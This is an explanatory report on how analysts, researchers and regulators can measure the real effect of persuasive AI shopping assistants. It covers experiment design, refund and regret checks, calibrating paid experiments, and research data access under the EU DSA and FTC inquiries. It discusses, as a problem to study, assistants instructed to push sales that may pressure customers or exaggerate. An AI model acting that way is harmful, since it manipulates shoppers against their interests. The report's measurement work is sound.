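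Small tests also exaggerate effects when their results are statistically significant. In the test with 100,000 people per group, an estimate has to be about 1.6 times the true effect to be significant. A company that runs many small tests and remembers only the significant ones will therefore overestimate how well its assistant sells. Only ten of the 25 experiments were large enough to reliably detect that a break-even campaign had any effect, and only three could reliably tell a 50% return from breaking even.

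Lewis and Rao's main warning is for analysts who estimate an advert's effect without an experiment. An advert that costs half a cent to show and earns $30 of profit per sale breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000 to buy. If the people who see it are one percentage point more likely to buy anyway than those who don't, that difference is 60 times as large as the break-even effect. Adjusting for customers' known traits would have to remove nearly all of the difference, and attribution removes none of it.

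### Random offers of a chat

If a shop has already given the assistant to everyone and won't take it away, the shop can still randomly invite some visitors to use it. Economists call this invitation an instrument, meaning something random that changes who chats but affects purchases only through the chat.

Suppose every visitor can open the chat, and a random half also see a banner that reads "Need help choosing?" Of those who see it, 15% open the chat, compared with 10% of the rest. The invited group buys at a rate of 2.25%, and the others at 2.20%. Dividing one difference by the other, as with the chat button, gives the estimated effect of chatting:

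(2.25 − 2.20) / (15 − 10) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point

*Encouragement Designs and Instrumental Variables for A/B Testing*, Spotify's guide to this method, calls people who act only when invited "compliers". The estimate applies only to them, and they are 5% of visitors here. It doesn't measure the assistant's effect on the 10% who chat without an invitation, although they may matter more to the shop. It is also imprecise, since detecting a difference of 0.05 percentage points in the purchase rate would take about 1.4 million visitors per group.

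The method needs three assumptions. First, the invitation must get more people to chat, which the shop can check by comparing chat rates with and without it. Second, it must not put off anyone who would otherwise have chatted. Third, like the chat button, it must not affect people who don't use the chat, which is hard to guarantee with a banner big enough to attract attention. If the banner lowered purchases by just 0.02 points among the 85% of visitors who never chat, the true effect on compliers would be about 1.3 points, a third higher than the estimate. Spotify suggests recalculating the result with plausible figures for such side effects.

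Some violations of the assumptions show up in the data. If the assumptions hold, the banner can only move people out of the group that doesn't chat, so buyers who never chatted can't be more common among invited visitors. If they are, the banner is probably selling products by itself. If visitors who neither chat nor buy are more common among those invited, the banner is driving people away. Sood (2025) builds a formal test on similar reasoning in *Testing the LATE Consequence that Only Compliers Move*. An invitation can pass these checks and still violate the assumptions slightly, which matters when the effect is small.

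An offer can also lead people to choose something other than what was offered. *Sharp Testable Implications of Encouragement Designs* (2024) gives the example of a family that receives an offer from Head Start, a US preschool programme, becomes more interested in preschool generally and chooses a different one. The camping shop's banner might similarly prompt visitors to ring the shop instead. For cases where some people react against an offer, *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) proposes using two offers that shift the numbers of compliers and contrary people in opposite directions. The resulting estimate is a mixture of the effects on both groups.

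The instruction to sell would probably not work as an instrument for pushiness, because it also changes how long the replies are and which products they mention. Some customers may end the chat in response to sales talk, so the instruction would make some conversations pushier and others shorter.

### Staggered rollouts

A larger retailer might launch its assistant in one country at a time. The analyst can then compare countries that have it with countries that don't have it yet. This works if sales in both groups would have followed the same trend without the assistant, so it fails if managers start with the markets they expect to grow or the ones in trouble.

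The usual sign of failure is that the countries' sales were already drifting apart before the switch. The company in *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* gave its agents an AI tool on different dates, and the researchers found no such drift in the 30 days before. None of the five agent traits they tested, such as experience, significantly predicted when an agent got the tool. But agents who worked only in chat got it about 29 days earlier on average than agents who also worked in other channels, which is a large gap, though it could be chance. Passing a check like this is weak evidence when there are few agents or countries.

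Even with a good rollout, a common way of analysing the data can get the sign of the assistant's effect wrong. Suppose Poland gets the assistant in March, and it raises orders by one per 1,000 visitors that month and by three in April, as customers get used to it. Japan gets it in April, and it raises orders there by one. Between March and April, Poland's rate rises by two and Japan's by one, so using Poland as the comparison for Japan makes the assistant appear to have reduced Japan's orders by one, although it raised them in both countries. Analysts can avoid this by comparing each country only with those that don't have the assistant yet. Once every country has it, no such comparison is possible, so measuring a long-term effect requires at least one country, or preferably a random share of customers, to go without.

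### Replacing one model with the next

Shops also change the model behind their assistant. If the new model is better at persuading people in paid experiments, sales before and after the change might show whether that advantage matters in practice. The comparison assumes nothing else changed at the same time, which is rarely true. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, points out that a launch often coincides with marketing, press coverage and seasonal demand, and that when everyone gets the new version at once, there is no comparison group.

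A new model may also improve sales without being more persuasive, since a shop would probably sell more if its chatbot stopped crashing. *Enabling Creative Exploration for Vibe Design Agents* (2026) describes a design platform that changed its default model in the middle of an experiment. In the control group, the share of tasks that hit a server error fell from 1.3% to 0.3%, and more tasks finished within a minute. The researchers don't attribute these changes to the new model, because the platform's traffic was changing too. They could still measure the effect of what they were testing because they had a control group throughout.

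Customers' curiosity about a new model can also distort a comparison between models. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), a study of chat logs, suggests that people who switch to a new model may start exploring again. This matters less in a shop where customers don't know which model they are talking to. A more common problem is that the company rewrites the assistant's instructions when it changes the model, which makes the effects of the two changes hard to separate. If it keeps the old instructions, they may not suit the new model, in which case the comparison will understate what the model can do.

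The best model replacements for an analyst to study are those the company didn't choose. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines one. A US export control directive cut off access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in June 2026, and most of its users switched to a weaker model. Hua compared 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used the weaker model all along. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of programmers' proposed code changes that projects accepted within a week by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 4.3.

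The same approach would work for sales if a supplier withdrew a model that many shops' assistants used. Sales at those shops should fall when the model goes and recover when it returns, while other shops' sales stay on trend. The season is much less likely to explain an effect that appears and then reverses. To check the design, the analyst can compare the two groups' trends across two periods when nobody had the model. Any difference must come from something else. Hua's check of this kind gave −2.6 points, with an interval of −6.2 to 1.1. That estimate is consistent with zero but larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure, so the study is of little use for measuring small effects.

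Tribbia proposes a way to estimate the effect of a new model even when it replaces the old one for everyone at once. A new model usually improves more at some tasks than others. If it writes much better Polish but only slightly better English, Polish shoppers' purchases should rise more than English speakers' purchases. This assumes that Polish and English sales would otherwise have changed in the same way, which might not be true during a Polish public holiday. Tribbia has tested the method only on simulated data, where the uncorrected estimates recovered 81% to 88% of the true effect.

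A shop that keeps the old model for a random 5% of customers needs none of these workarounds.

### What happens after the sale

More orders could mean that the assistant helped people buy things they are glad to have, or that it pressured them. Later records help to tell which, especially in the three-group test, where the analyst can follow everyone in each group for months.

She should count refunds per visitor, not only per order. Suppose that, per 10,000 visitors, the neutral assistant leads to 220 orders and 22 refunds, and the selling assistant to 230 orders and 28 refunds. The refund rate rises only from 10% to 12%, but the selling assistant brought in ten extra orders and six extra refunds. If the other customers behaved the same with either assistant, 60% of the extra orders were refunded. The average returns and ratings that Fang and colleagues found reassuring could hide a pattern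 like this.

Extra refunds are also easier to detect than extra sales. Detecting a rise in refunds from 0.22% to 0.28% of visitors would take about 109,000 visitors per group, because the rise is large relative to the starting rate. A test large enough to detect the extra orders, with 345,000 visitors per group, would easily detect the extra refunds too.

Different combinations of results suggest different explanations:

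| With the selling assistant, compared with the neutral one | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More orders, no extra refunds, and customers come back as often | Customers are happy with what they bought |
| More orders, but also more refunds, cancellations and complaints | Customers felt pressured, or the assistant exaggerated |
| More orders this month and fewer in the next few | Customers bought sooner, not more |
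| More orders for the promoted tent, but the same total spending | Customers switched from another product |
| The same number of orders, but fewer visitors return | The sales talk put people off |

Refunds, cancellations and complaints are all inconclusive. Refunds may rise because the assistant sold more boots, which often don't fit. Cancellations are useful for subscriptions, but many people forget to cancel, so it is better to check at the first renewal than in the first week. Complaints are often too rare to show small differences.

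Satisfaction scores need the most caution, because a pleasant conversation can raise them without helping the customer. In a trial described in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese retailer Alibaba gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer service agents. Their customers rated the service more highly, but were just as likely as other customers to come back with the same problem within three days.

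Total spending over a year, minus refunds, is the best single measure for the shop, because it accounts for purchases that customers would otherwise have made later. But it is very noisy. In one 105-day campaign that Lewis and Rao studied, customers spent $126 on average, with a standard deviation of $490. Detecting a gain of $1 per person would take almost 3.8 million people per group. Most shops will have to rely on refunds and repeat visits instead.

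The analyst can also test for regret directly, as Salvi and colleagues did with the sponsored books. A week after the sale, the shop could write to a random half of the buyers in each group, explain what instructions the assistant had and offer a free return. Some people will accept any free return, so the analyst would measure regret by how much more the message raises returns among the selling assistant's customers than among the neutral assistant's.

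### Calibrating paid experiments

Most evidence on AI persuasion will probably keep coming from paid experiments, because they are cheaper and researchers can publish the results. Researchers could use company records to learn how to translate these results into effects on real customers.

To do this, the analyst takes perhaps ten versions of the assistant, each with a different model or set of instructions, and tests them all in both settings. Paid participants use a copy of the shop, and she measures how much each version raises the share who buy. Real customers who open the chat get one of the same ten versions at random. Each version then has a paid effect and a field effect, both measured against the neutral assistant, and she fits a line through the ten points:

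field effect = a + b × paid effect

The slope, b, measures how much of a difference between versions in the experiment carries over to customers. If b is 0.05, a version that does 20 percentage points better with paid participants does 1 point better with customers. The constant, a, is the expected field effect of a version that has no effect on paid participants.

The field half would need about 122,000 chats, or about 12,200 for each of ten versions. A retailer with five million chats a year gets that many in nine days. The versions should differ widely, from old models with mild instructions to new ones with forceful instructions. If they all perform about alike, as in the second petition experiment, the slope will mostly reflect chance.

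Errors in measuring the paid results make the slope look too small. If the versions' true paid effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the typical error in measuring each is also 2 points, half the variation between the measured effects is noise, and the estimated slope will be about half the true one. Tribbia corrects for a similar problem by dividing the estimate by a reliability score, the share of the variation that is real. In the simulation, where the true value was 1, this changed an estimate of 0.876 to 1.017.

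A slope close to 1 would mean that paid experiments measure roughly what happens in shops, and that a model that persuades 20 percentage points more people in an experiment could cause a similar jump in sales. The field results so far make this unlikely. A slope near zero would mean that a model's persuasiveness in paid experiments predicts little about its effect on customers, perhaps because most people open a chat to ask about delivery and leave once they know. Such experiments would then be a poor basis for regulators to decide which models need limits.

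Paid experiments can still be useful if the slope is small. If b is 0.05 but the ten points lie close to the line, the experiments exaggerate the differences between versions twentyfold but still rank the versions correctly, so researchers could divide the measured differences by 20. If the points are scattered, no such correction would help.

Hua's study of programmers includes something close to a flat slope. In six model upgrades, the new model scored 5 to 18 points higher on a standard coding test, but the share of code changes that projects accepted didn't rise significantly after any of them. This isn't a clean test, because the programmers chose when to upgrade. There was also little room for improvement, since projects already accepted about 94% of the changes, usually because the programmer approved their own work. A shop's slope could also be flat because nearly everyone who opens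 the chat has already decided whether to buy, which would leave even a very persuasive assistant with few people to persuade.

Before relying on the line, the analyst should use it to predict the next model's field effect from its result in a paid experiment, write the prediction down, and then test the model on customers. She would also need to fit a new line for each kind of decision, because a line fitted to tent purchases may not work for pension choices or votes.

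## Voluntary data sharing and its record

The camping shop's analyst can run her tests because the owner lets her. Outside researchers also need permission, unless the law gives them a right to the data. A few organisations have shared their records voluntarily, and researchers' experience with those records suggests what to expect if companies that use AI to sell did the same.

### Every trial from two nudge units

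A nudge unit is a team that helps government agencies test small changes to things like letters and emails, such as a simpler reminder to re-enrol in a savings plan. Two American units, the Office of Evaluation Sciences and the North American office of the Behavioral Insights Team, kept a record of every trial they ran from 2015 onwards and shared it with DellaVigna and Linos. Their paper *RCTs to Scale* (2022) compares the results with those of published nudge experiments. By July 2019 the units had run 165 trials, and 87% had never appeared in a journal or working paper.

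| | Published in journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable trials | 26 | 126 |
| People | 505,337 | about 23.5 million |
| People who got each nudge (median) | 484 | 10,006 |
| Smallest effect a typical trial could reliably detect | 6.3 pp | 0.8 pp |
| Average effect | 8.7 pp | 1.4 pp |

Most of the gap comes from publication bias. A small trial usually needs a large effect or some luck to get a statistically significant result, and DellaVigna and Linos estimate that trials without a significant result were a tenth as likely to be published. They estimate that the journals' average would have been 3.9 points without this bias, which therefore explains 4.8 points of the 7.3-point gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For instance, the academics used face-to-face contact more often, while the units mostly sent letters and emails.

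The two-thirds figure is rough because the 3.9 has a standard error of 1.9. In a 2020 draft, DellaVigna and Linos had concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap.

DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the units' average effect. The median academic predicted 4.0 percentage points and the median nudge practitioner predicted 1.95, perhaps because practitioners had seen more of the trials that failed.

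The largest paid experiments on AI persuasion have far bigger samples than the typical published nudge study, so publication bias probably distorts them less. Company figures are more worrying, because sellers can publish only their best results. The nudge units avoided this problem by recording every trial, but a retailer has more to lose than these government units by sharing its failures.

### Upworthy's headline tests

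Upworthy, an American media site famous for its headlines, tested several combinations of headline and image for each article on randomly chosen readers. After it merged with Good Worldwide in 2017, the merged company gave researchers its full test history. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) published 32,487 tests from 2013 to 2015 in *The Upworthy Research Archive*, which anyone can download.

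For each version, the archive gives the headline, the number of people who saw it and the number who clicked. It contains no sales data, and it poses little risk to privacy because it contains nothing about individual readers. A shop could publish the same kind of record for its chatbot tests, listing each version's instructions and the number of visitors, buyers and refunds. If the instructions are a trade secret, the shop could wait to publish until it had retired that version.

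Matias and colleagues split the Upworthy archive at random so that researchers could look for patterns in 4,873 tests and check them in another 22,743. According to Matias (2024), one team found that negative words in headlines brought more clicks and positive words brought fewer. Another team compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that longer ones did better. Upworthy's editors would have struggled to learn these patterns from any single test.

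In 2023 an outside scientist noticed signs that some tests might not have been properly randomized. The likely cause was a cache, a service that stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everyone the same headline until the stored copy expired, then switched to the next one. The fault may have affected 7,004 tests, or 22% of the archive. Matias and colleagues had interviewed engineers and read the code before publishing, but another company ran the cache, so they couldn't see the problem in Upworthy's code. Seven teams that had published causal findings repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and none of their conclusions changed materially.

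An outsider could spot the fault because the data were public. Fixing it took a lot of unpaid work, since the archive had no funder.

The archive has other weaknesses that a shop's records would probably share. Editors could watch the results come in and stop a test whenever they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. A headline that gets more clicks also may not leave readers any happier with the article.

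### Social Science One and the missing users

In 2018 Facebook faced heavy criticism because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained millions of users' data without their consent. Gary King and Nathaniel Persily, two American professors, founded Social Science One to give academics access to Facebook's data. In *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019), they explain that companies will let an academic see everything or publish freely, but not both.

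They solved this by giving these privileges to different people. A small group of senior academics would see whatever they needed inside the company but give up the right to publish from it without the company's permission. Other researchers would propose studies, receive data and publish without the company's approval. The senior group would vouch for the data and have a duty to tell the public if the company broke its promises. Eight foundations with different political leanings agreed to pay for the research.

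King and Persily, in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, say they expected the data to take two months to prepare, but it took twenty. Facebook, which had paid a $5 billion fine after the scandal, took a strict view of privacy law. In August 2019 the funders gave Facebook until 30 September to deliver, according to the *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (2019). The funders then declined to extend their support, and the Hewlett Foundation, one of the eight funders, blamed technical and legal complexities. Social Science One's European advisers complained publicly that researchers had received data "extremely limited in scientific value".

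The full dataset arrived in February 2020. It described 38 million web links that people had shared on Facebook, with totals for how many users saw, clicked or shared each one. Facebook (2020) said it had spent more than $11 million and assigned more than 20 full-time staff to the work.

In September 2021 researchers learned that the American figures covered only about half of Facebook's US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reports that the data included only people who had engaged with political pages enough to reveal their leanings. In *Addendum to: Research note*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier analysis with corrected data, and the share of clicks that went to fake news fell from 10% to 7%. The error had made Facebook look worse, so it was probably an honest mistake.

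Allen and colleagues had a clue to the error before Facebook admitted it. Data from the research firm Nielsen, filtered to match Facebook's, had given a different figure, 7%, but other differences between the datasets could have explained the gap. Sales data would be easier to check because orders should add up to the revenue in the company's audited accounts. A file that left out half the customers would fail that test.

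### Meta and the 2020 election

Facebook's next, more ambitious project with academics was a set of experiments on consenting users around the 2020 US election. In one, some users saw posts in date order instead of the order chosen by Facebook's algorithm. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who both chaired committees at Social Science One, chose 15 other researchers to help run the experiments. Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or restrict their questions and conclusions.

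Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison observed the project for three years, including more than 500 hours of meetings. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy, but concluded that it was "independence by permission" and not a model for future projects. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) maintains that the academics had full independence. (Facebook's parent company had become Meta in 2021.)

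Wagner explained his verdict to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The academics had the final say over how to design studies and interpret results, but Meta could refuse requests on privacy or legal grounds and wouldn't let them invent new features to test. They also never had the raw data. Meta refused one team's request for data on who follows whom. After *Science* had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher remarked that an analysis of such data could have been done. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

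Meta also influenced which papers came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the four experiments they thought least likely to find large effects. These were also the quickest to analyse, so the advice may have been innocent, but many of the resulting headlines suggested that Facebook wasn't to blame for polarisation.

One of the four papers found that people using Facebook's ordinary feed saw 40.9% less content from untrustworthy sources than people who saw posts in date order. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) challenged the paper, pointing out that it hadn't reported 63 emergency changes Meta made to the ordinary feed during the study to reduce misinformation after the election. They estimated that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% in that period, so part of the benefit credited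 to the ordinary feed may have come from temporary measures.

They don't claim to know how large that part is. Their definition of an untrustworthy source differs from the paper's, and the dates of the two analyses don't match exactly. The paper had also acknowledged that a different ranking system might give different results.

Bagchi and colleagues made their estimate with the dataset Facebook had released through Social Science One. Without that earlier release, outsiders would have found it much harder to check the later study. Facebook hasn't updated the dataset since 2022.

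The collaboration was also slow. Its first papers took three years, and Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) published another four and a half years after the election. A study of a sales chatbot that took this long would describe a model that few shops still used.

### Terms that protect independence

The three projects that relied on company data had very different terms:

| | Who chose the questions | What researchers could use | Company's control over publication | Who paid |
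|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upworthy archive | Anyone who downloaded the data | Totals for each version | None | Nobody |
| Social Science One | Researchers, within the topic of social media and democracy | Totals for each link, with random errors added | None | Foundations at first; Facebook prepared the data |
| Meta election project | Academics, within limits set by Meta | Code and results, but no raw data | Could object on privacy or legal grounds | Meta, but academics took no pay |

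For AI sales data, the choice of questions matters most. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* points out that companies can steer research by deciding what to share. In the retailer partnership behind Fang and colleagues' study, managers chose which AI tools to test. The safest arrangement would give researchers a list of every test a company ran in a given period, with the main result of each, and let them pick which to study in detail.

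Preregistration means writing down the questions and planned analysis before seeing the results. It stops researchers from searching for a flattering finding, but the disputed Facebook paper was preregistered and its control group still changed. The company should therefore keep a dated log of changes to its systems. For a chatbot, the log would cover the model, its instructions, any discounts and what the holdout group sees.

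A fair contract could give the company a month before publication to check a draft for personal data and trade secrets, but no right to object to the findings. Someone independent should settle disagreements, because a company can easily cite privacy to block an embarrassing result.

Researchers who can't hold the raw data still need a way to check it. An independent auditor could compare the researchers' file with the company's accounts, or the researchers could run their own code on the company's records.

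Who should fund the research is harder to settle. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that half the social media research in top journals had ties to industry through funding, collaboration or employment, and that most of those ties were undisclosed. Refusing company money avoids funding ties but favours well-funded universities, as Wagner noted about the Meta project. Foundations can withdraw their support, as they did from Social Science One. King and Persily suggest that companies could pay into an independent trust that funds the research, with no say over who receives the money.

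### Secure rooms, added noise and synthetic data

Companies can share some data and still protect customers. One method is a secure room, now usually a locked-down server. According to Social Science One's *Request for Proposals*, researchers use a server with no internet connection to analyse links shared on Facebook. This makes the data much harder to copy or leak, so the method suits chat transcripts.

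Researchers who analyze data on a secure server depend on whoever runs it. Facebook admits new researchers once a quarter and won't negotiate its contract unless a term is illegal where the researcher works. A university or other third party could run the server instead. But a secure server doesn't correct errors already in the data, as with the file that was missing half the American users.

Another method, differential privacy, adds random errors to published totals so that nobody can work out whether a particular person is in the data. Suppose the camping shop publishes the number of buyers in each test group, after adding errors with a standard deviation of 14. With 10,000 visitors per group, each number already varies by about that much by chance, so the errors make the test about as imprecise as a test with half as many visitors. With 345,000 visitors per group, the same errors widen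 the margin of error by about 1%.

The errors added to protect privacy distort figures more for small groups, such as elderly customers who chatted late at night. Spending is also harder to protect than the number of buyers, because one customer can spend thousands. Companies usually have to cap each person's spending in the data, which could hide the overspending that researchers want to find. Facebook's *URL Shares FAQ* warns that an analysis that ignores the added errors can get the direction of an effect wrong. *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases* (Evans and King, 2022) provides a correction, but it can't restore the lost precision.

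Synthetic data are records of invented customers, generated by software to follow the same general patterns as the real records. Researchers can use them to write and test code, then run it on the real records in a secure room. Synthetic data alone are a poor basis for conclusions because they contain only the patterns the software copied. If older customers return more of what the chatbot sells them, but the software didn't copy the link between age and returns, researchers won't find that link in the synthetic data. Software that copies the real records too closely may also reproduce real customers' details.

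### Chat logs that users donate

No AI developer appears to have publicly agreed in 2025 or 2026 to give outside researchers conversations linked to sales. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) still names the Meta election project as the most notable case of a platform opening its experiments to academics. Researchers who want ordinary AI conversations often get them from users instead.

For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under EU privacy law to request their ChatGPT data, then donated it. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a data firm paid people to share their ChatGPT or Gemini histories. WildChat is a collection of conversations from free chatbots whose users agreed that their chats could be published, but heavy users are over-represented in it, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026).

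Researchers can already study shopping through chat logs licensed with users' consent, as *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) does. Its author founded Aiso, a company that helps brands appear in AI answers. An AI classified the conversations without a separate human check. Even with that check, the logs would show only what users wrote, not whether they later paid.

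When users donate their chats, the company doesn't choose which conversations researchers see, but many users won't take part. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) draws on a survey of 303 people who used companion chatbots, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats and 130 supplied usable transcripts. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that donors were more likely to be single, had used the chatbot longer, and had told it more about themselves.

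Donors can also help join records that different companies hold. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), researchers recontacted 767 people whose ChatGPT use they had already measured, and 425 of them supplied their Prolific work history. Shoppers could similarly donate their chats and order histories, which would connect a conversation to a sale without an agreement between OpenAI and the shop.

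Those records still wouldn't include a chatbot's hidden instructions or a holdout group. Researchers could create a holdout group by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that hides ChatGPT's adverts from a random half of them. They could then compare the two halves' orders. Detecting an effect as small as the camping shop's would take about 160,000 volunteers, far more than the 300 in *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

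## Legal access and independent audits

Without legal access, researchers get only the data a company chooses to share. Laws in the EU, the US and the UK can compel companies to hand over records. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, is the most useful for studying persuasion because it lets outside researchers request a company's internal data.

### Which companies the EU law covers

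The right to internal data applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission had designated about 25 of them by September 2026, including social networks, Google Search and marketplaces such as Amazon and AliExpress. The camping shop is far too small. Large companies also fall outside the rules if they aren't platforms under the Act, such as retailers that sell only their own goods and firms that rent out sales chatbots or text voters for campaigns.

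The European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal. The extra duties that come with designation don't apply until January 2027, so researchers can't yet use the Act to get ChatGPT's data.

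It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the rules will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that many conversations never involve a web search. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the risks of these chats, because the Act extends to systems related to a designated service. This matters for persuasion because someone asking which tent to buy will probably trigger a search, but someone talking about loneliness or debt may not.

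OpenAI will also have to publish a database of the adverts it shows in the EU. The Act requires such databases to include each advert's content, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. They don't have to include clicks or sales, so they would mainly help measure reach.

### How a researcher gets internal data

The Act's Article 40 creates two rights. One covers data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts. The other covers internal data, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) explains how it works:

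1. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests relevant to the project, disclose the project's funding, show that the data will be secure and promise to publish the results free of charge.
2. The researcher applies through an online portal. The national regulator in the country where the company has its EU base makes the decision. For most of these companies, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.
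3. The regulator has 80 working days to decide, although it can take longer if it gives reasons. If it approves the application, it sends the company a formal request that sets a deadline and the form of access, such as a secure server.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator has 15 days to respond.
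5. If the company still objects, it can request mediation at its own expense, which the regulator may decline. It can also go to court.

The process lasts almost eight months if every step through the end of mediation takes the maximum time allowed. Researchers outside the EU can also apply, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*, but their research must concern risks in the EU.

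The research must also concern "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public health, minors, people's well-being and fundamental rights such as consumer protection. A study that only measured how well Amazon's shopping assistant sells would probably fail this test, but a study of whether the assistant pushes people in debt to overspend would have a better case.

The European Commission's examples of the data covered include the results of A/B tests (randomised comparisons of two versions of a service), what individual users saw and did, how adverts were targeted, and the prices and quantities of goods sold. For a marketplace with its own chatbot, that would cover much of what the camping shop's analyst needed. Companies must also supply logs of changes to their systems, which would have helped outsiders spot Meta's emergency changes during the 2020 election study. Commercial interests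 aren't automatic grounds for refusal, though they may justify tighter security.

The biggest gap is that a company can share only data that exist, so if it gave its chatbot to every customer at once, there is no holdout group to request. Researchers may also not know what to ask for. Companies must publish catalogues of their data, but Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called them superficial in a talk summarised in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

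### The first requests

In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying with a colleague for TikTok data on paid political content on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven criteria. Among other things, it found that they hadn't proved their status as researchers, justified the data they wanted or shown enough about security. They had proof of their university jobs, but it wasn't in one of the regulator's official languages.

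They accept much of the blame, since they applied before regulators had published guidance. Their main lesson is that an application is a legal procedure, and that applicants need their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start. This favours large universities, much as the Meta election project did.

By 19 May 2026 regulators had received 49 applications, mostly for social media data, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026) reports that an EU official said at the time that nobody had yet obtained access. Bruns's notes on Weller's talk in mid-September still record no approvals. Two weeks before the talk, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that AlgorithmWatch, a German non-profit, was already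 using this kind of access to study Google's AI-written search summaries. That was probably premature, because AlgorithmWatch itself has described only a request for Google's data on how many people still visit websites after searches and how many just read the summary.

Enforcement has been tougher on public data. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, its first decision that a company had broken the Act. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) reports that about €40 million of this was for failures on researchers' access to public data, and that the Commission accepted X's plan to fix them in July 2026. The Commission also reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta over public data in October 2025. These cases show that the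 Commission will punish companies for obstructing researchers, but none of them involved internal data such as test results or sales.

This process is slow, as the Meta election project was, so a study of a sales chatbot might describe a model the company had already replaced. If the company had kept the old model, researchers could still test it in a paid experiment and compare the result with the field result, which would help calibrate paid experiments.

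### Yearly audits

Article 37 of the Act requires each designated service to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors must have access to the company's data and premises and can't have recently sold it related services. They give an overall opinion on whether the company has met its duties. If they recommend changes, the company has a month to say what it will do and to justify anything it rejects. It must then publish the audit, but can remove confidential information.

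These audits check compliance with the law and don't have to measure persuasion. An auditor could ask whether OpenAI has assessed the risk of adverts appearing in conversations where users are emotionally vulnerable, and test whether its safeguards work. They wouldn't have to find out what people bought after seeing those adverts.

The first platforms took on their duties in August 2023 and published their first audits in late 2024. On the same timetable, OpenAI's first audit would appear around spring 2028.

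### What American and British regulators can demand

In the US, outside researchers have no comparable right, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can collect records itself. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency order companies to answer detailed questions about their business, even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law.

In July 2024 the FTC ordered eight companies, including Mastercard, JPMorgan Chase and McKinsey, to provide information about "surveillance pricing", the use of personal data to set individual prices. In January 2025 FTC staff published initial findings that the companies could tailor prices and offers using details as fine as a shopper's mouse movements or an abandoned basket. Because the staff had to protect confidential information, they illustrated the findings with invented examples. In one, a shopper whose data suggest she is a new parent sees more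 expensive baby thermometers at the top of her results.

That example involves steering as well as pricing, and a similar inquiry could cover sales chatbots. In September 2025, the FTC opened a related inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from users' engagement, how they test for harm before and after release, and how they use what people tell the chatbots. The answers about making money could show whether a company knows that its chatbot keeps lonely people paying.

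These orders reach companies the EU law misses, such as private vendors, and the FTC can ask several firms the same questions. But it has to protect trade secrets, so it usually publishes general findings instead of data. It also tends to pick nine or fewer companies, because sending identical questions to ten or more requires clearance from the White House budget office. Some inquiries take years. The FTC ordered social media and video companies to describe their data practices in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. Because the orders ask for information, they are poorly suited to making a company run a new experiment.

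The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows ministers to require online services to share information with independent researchers studying online safety. Researchers can't get access this way until a minister makes regulations, which would set out who qualifies and on what grounds a company can refuse. Online safety mainly means protection from illegal content and content that harms children. A study of a chatbot that encourages teenagers to hurt themselves might fit, but a study of one that pressures customers to buy tents probably wouldn't.

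### Bans and thresholds for manipulation

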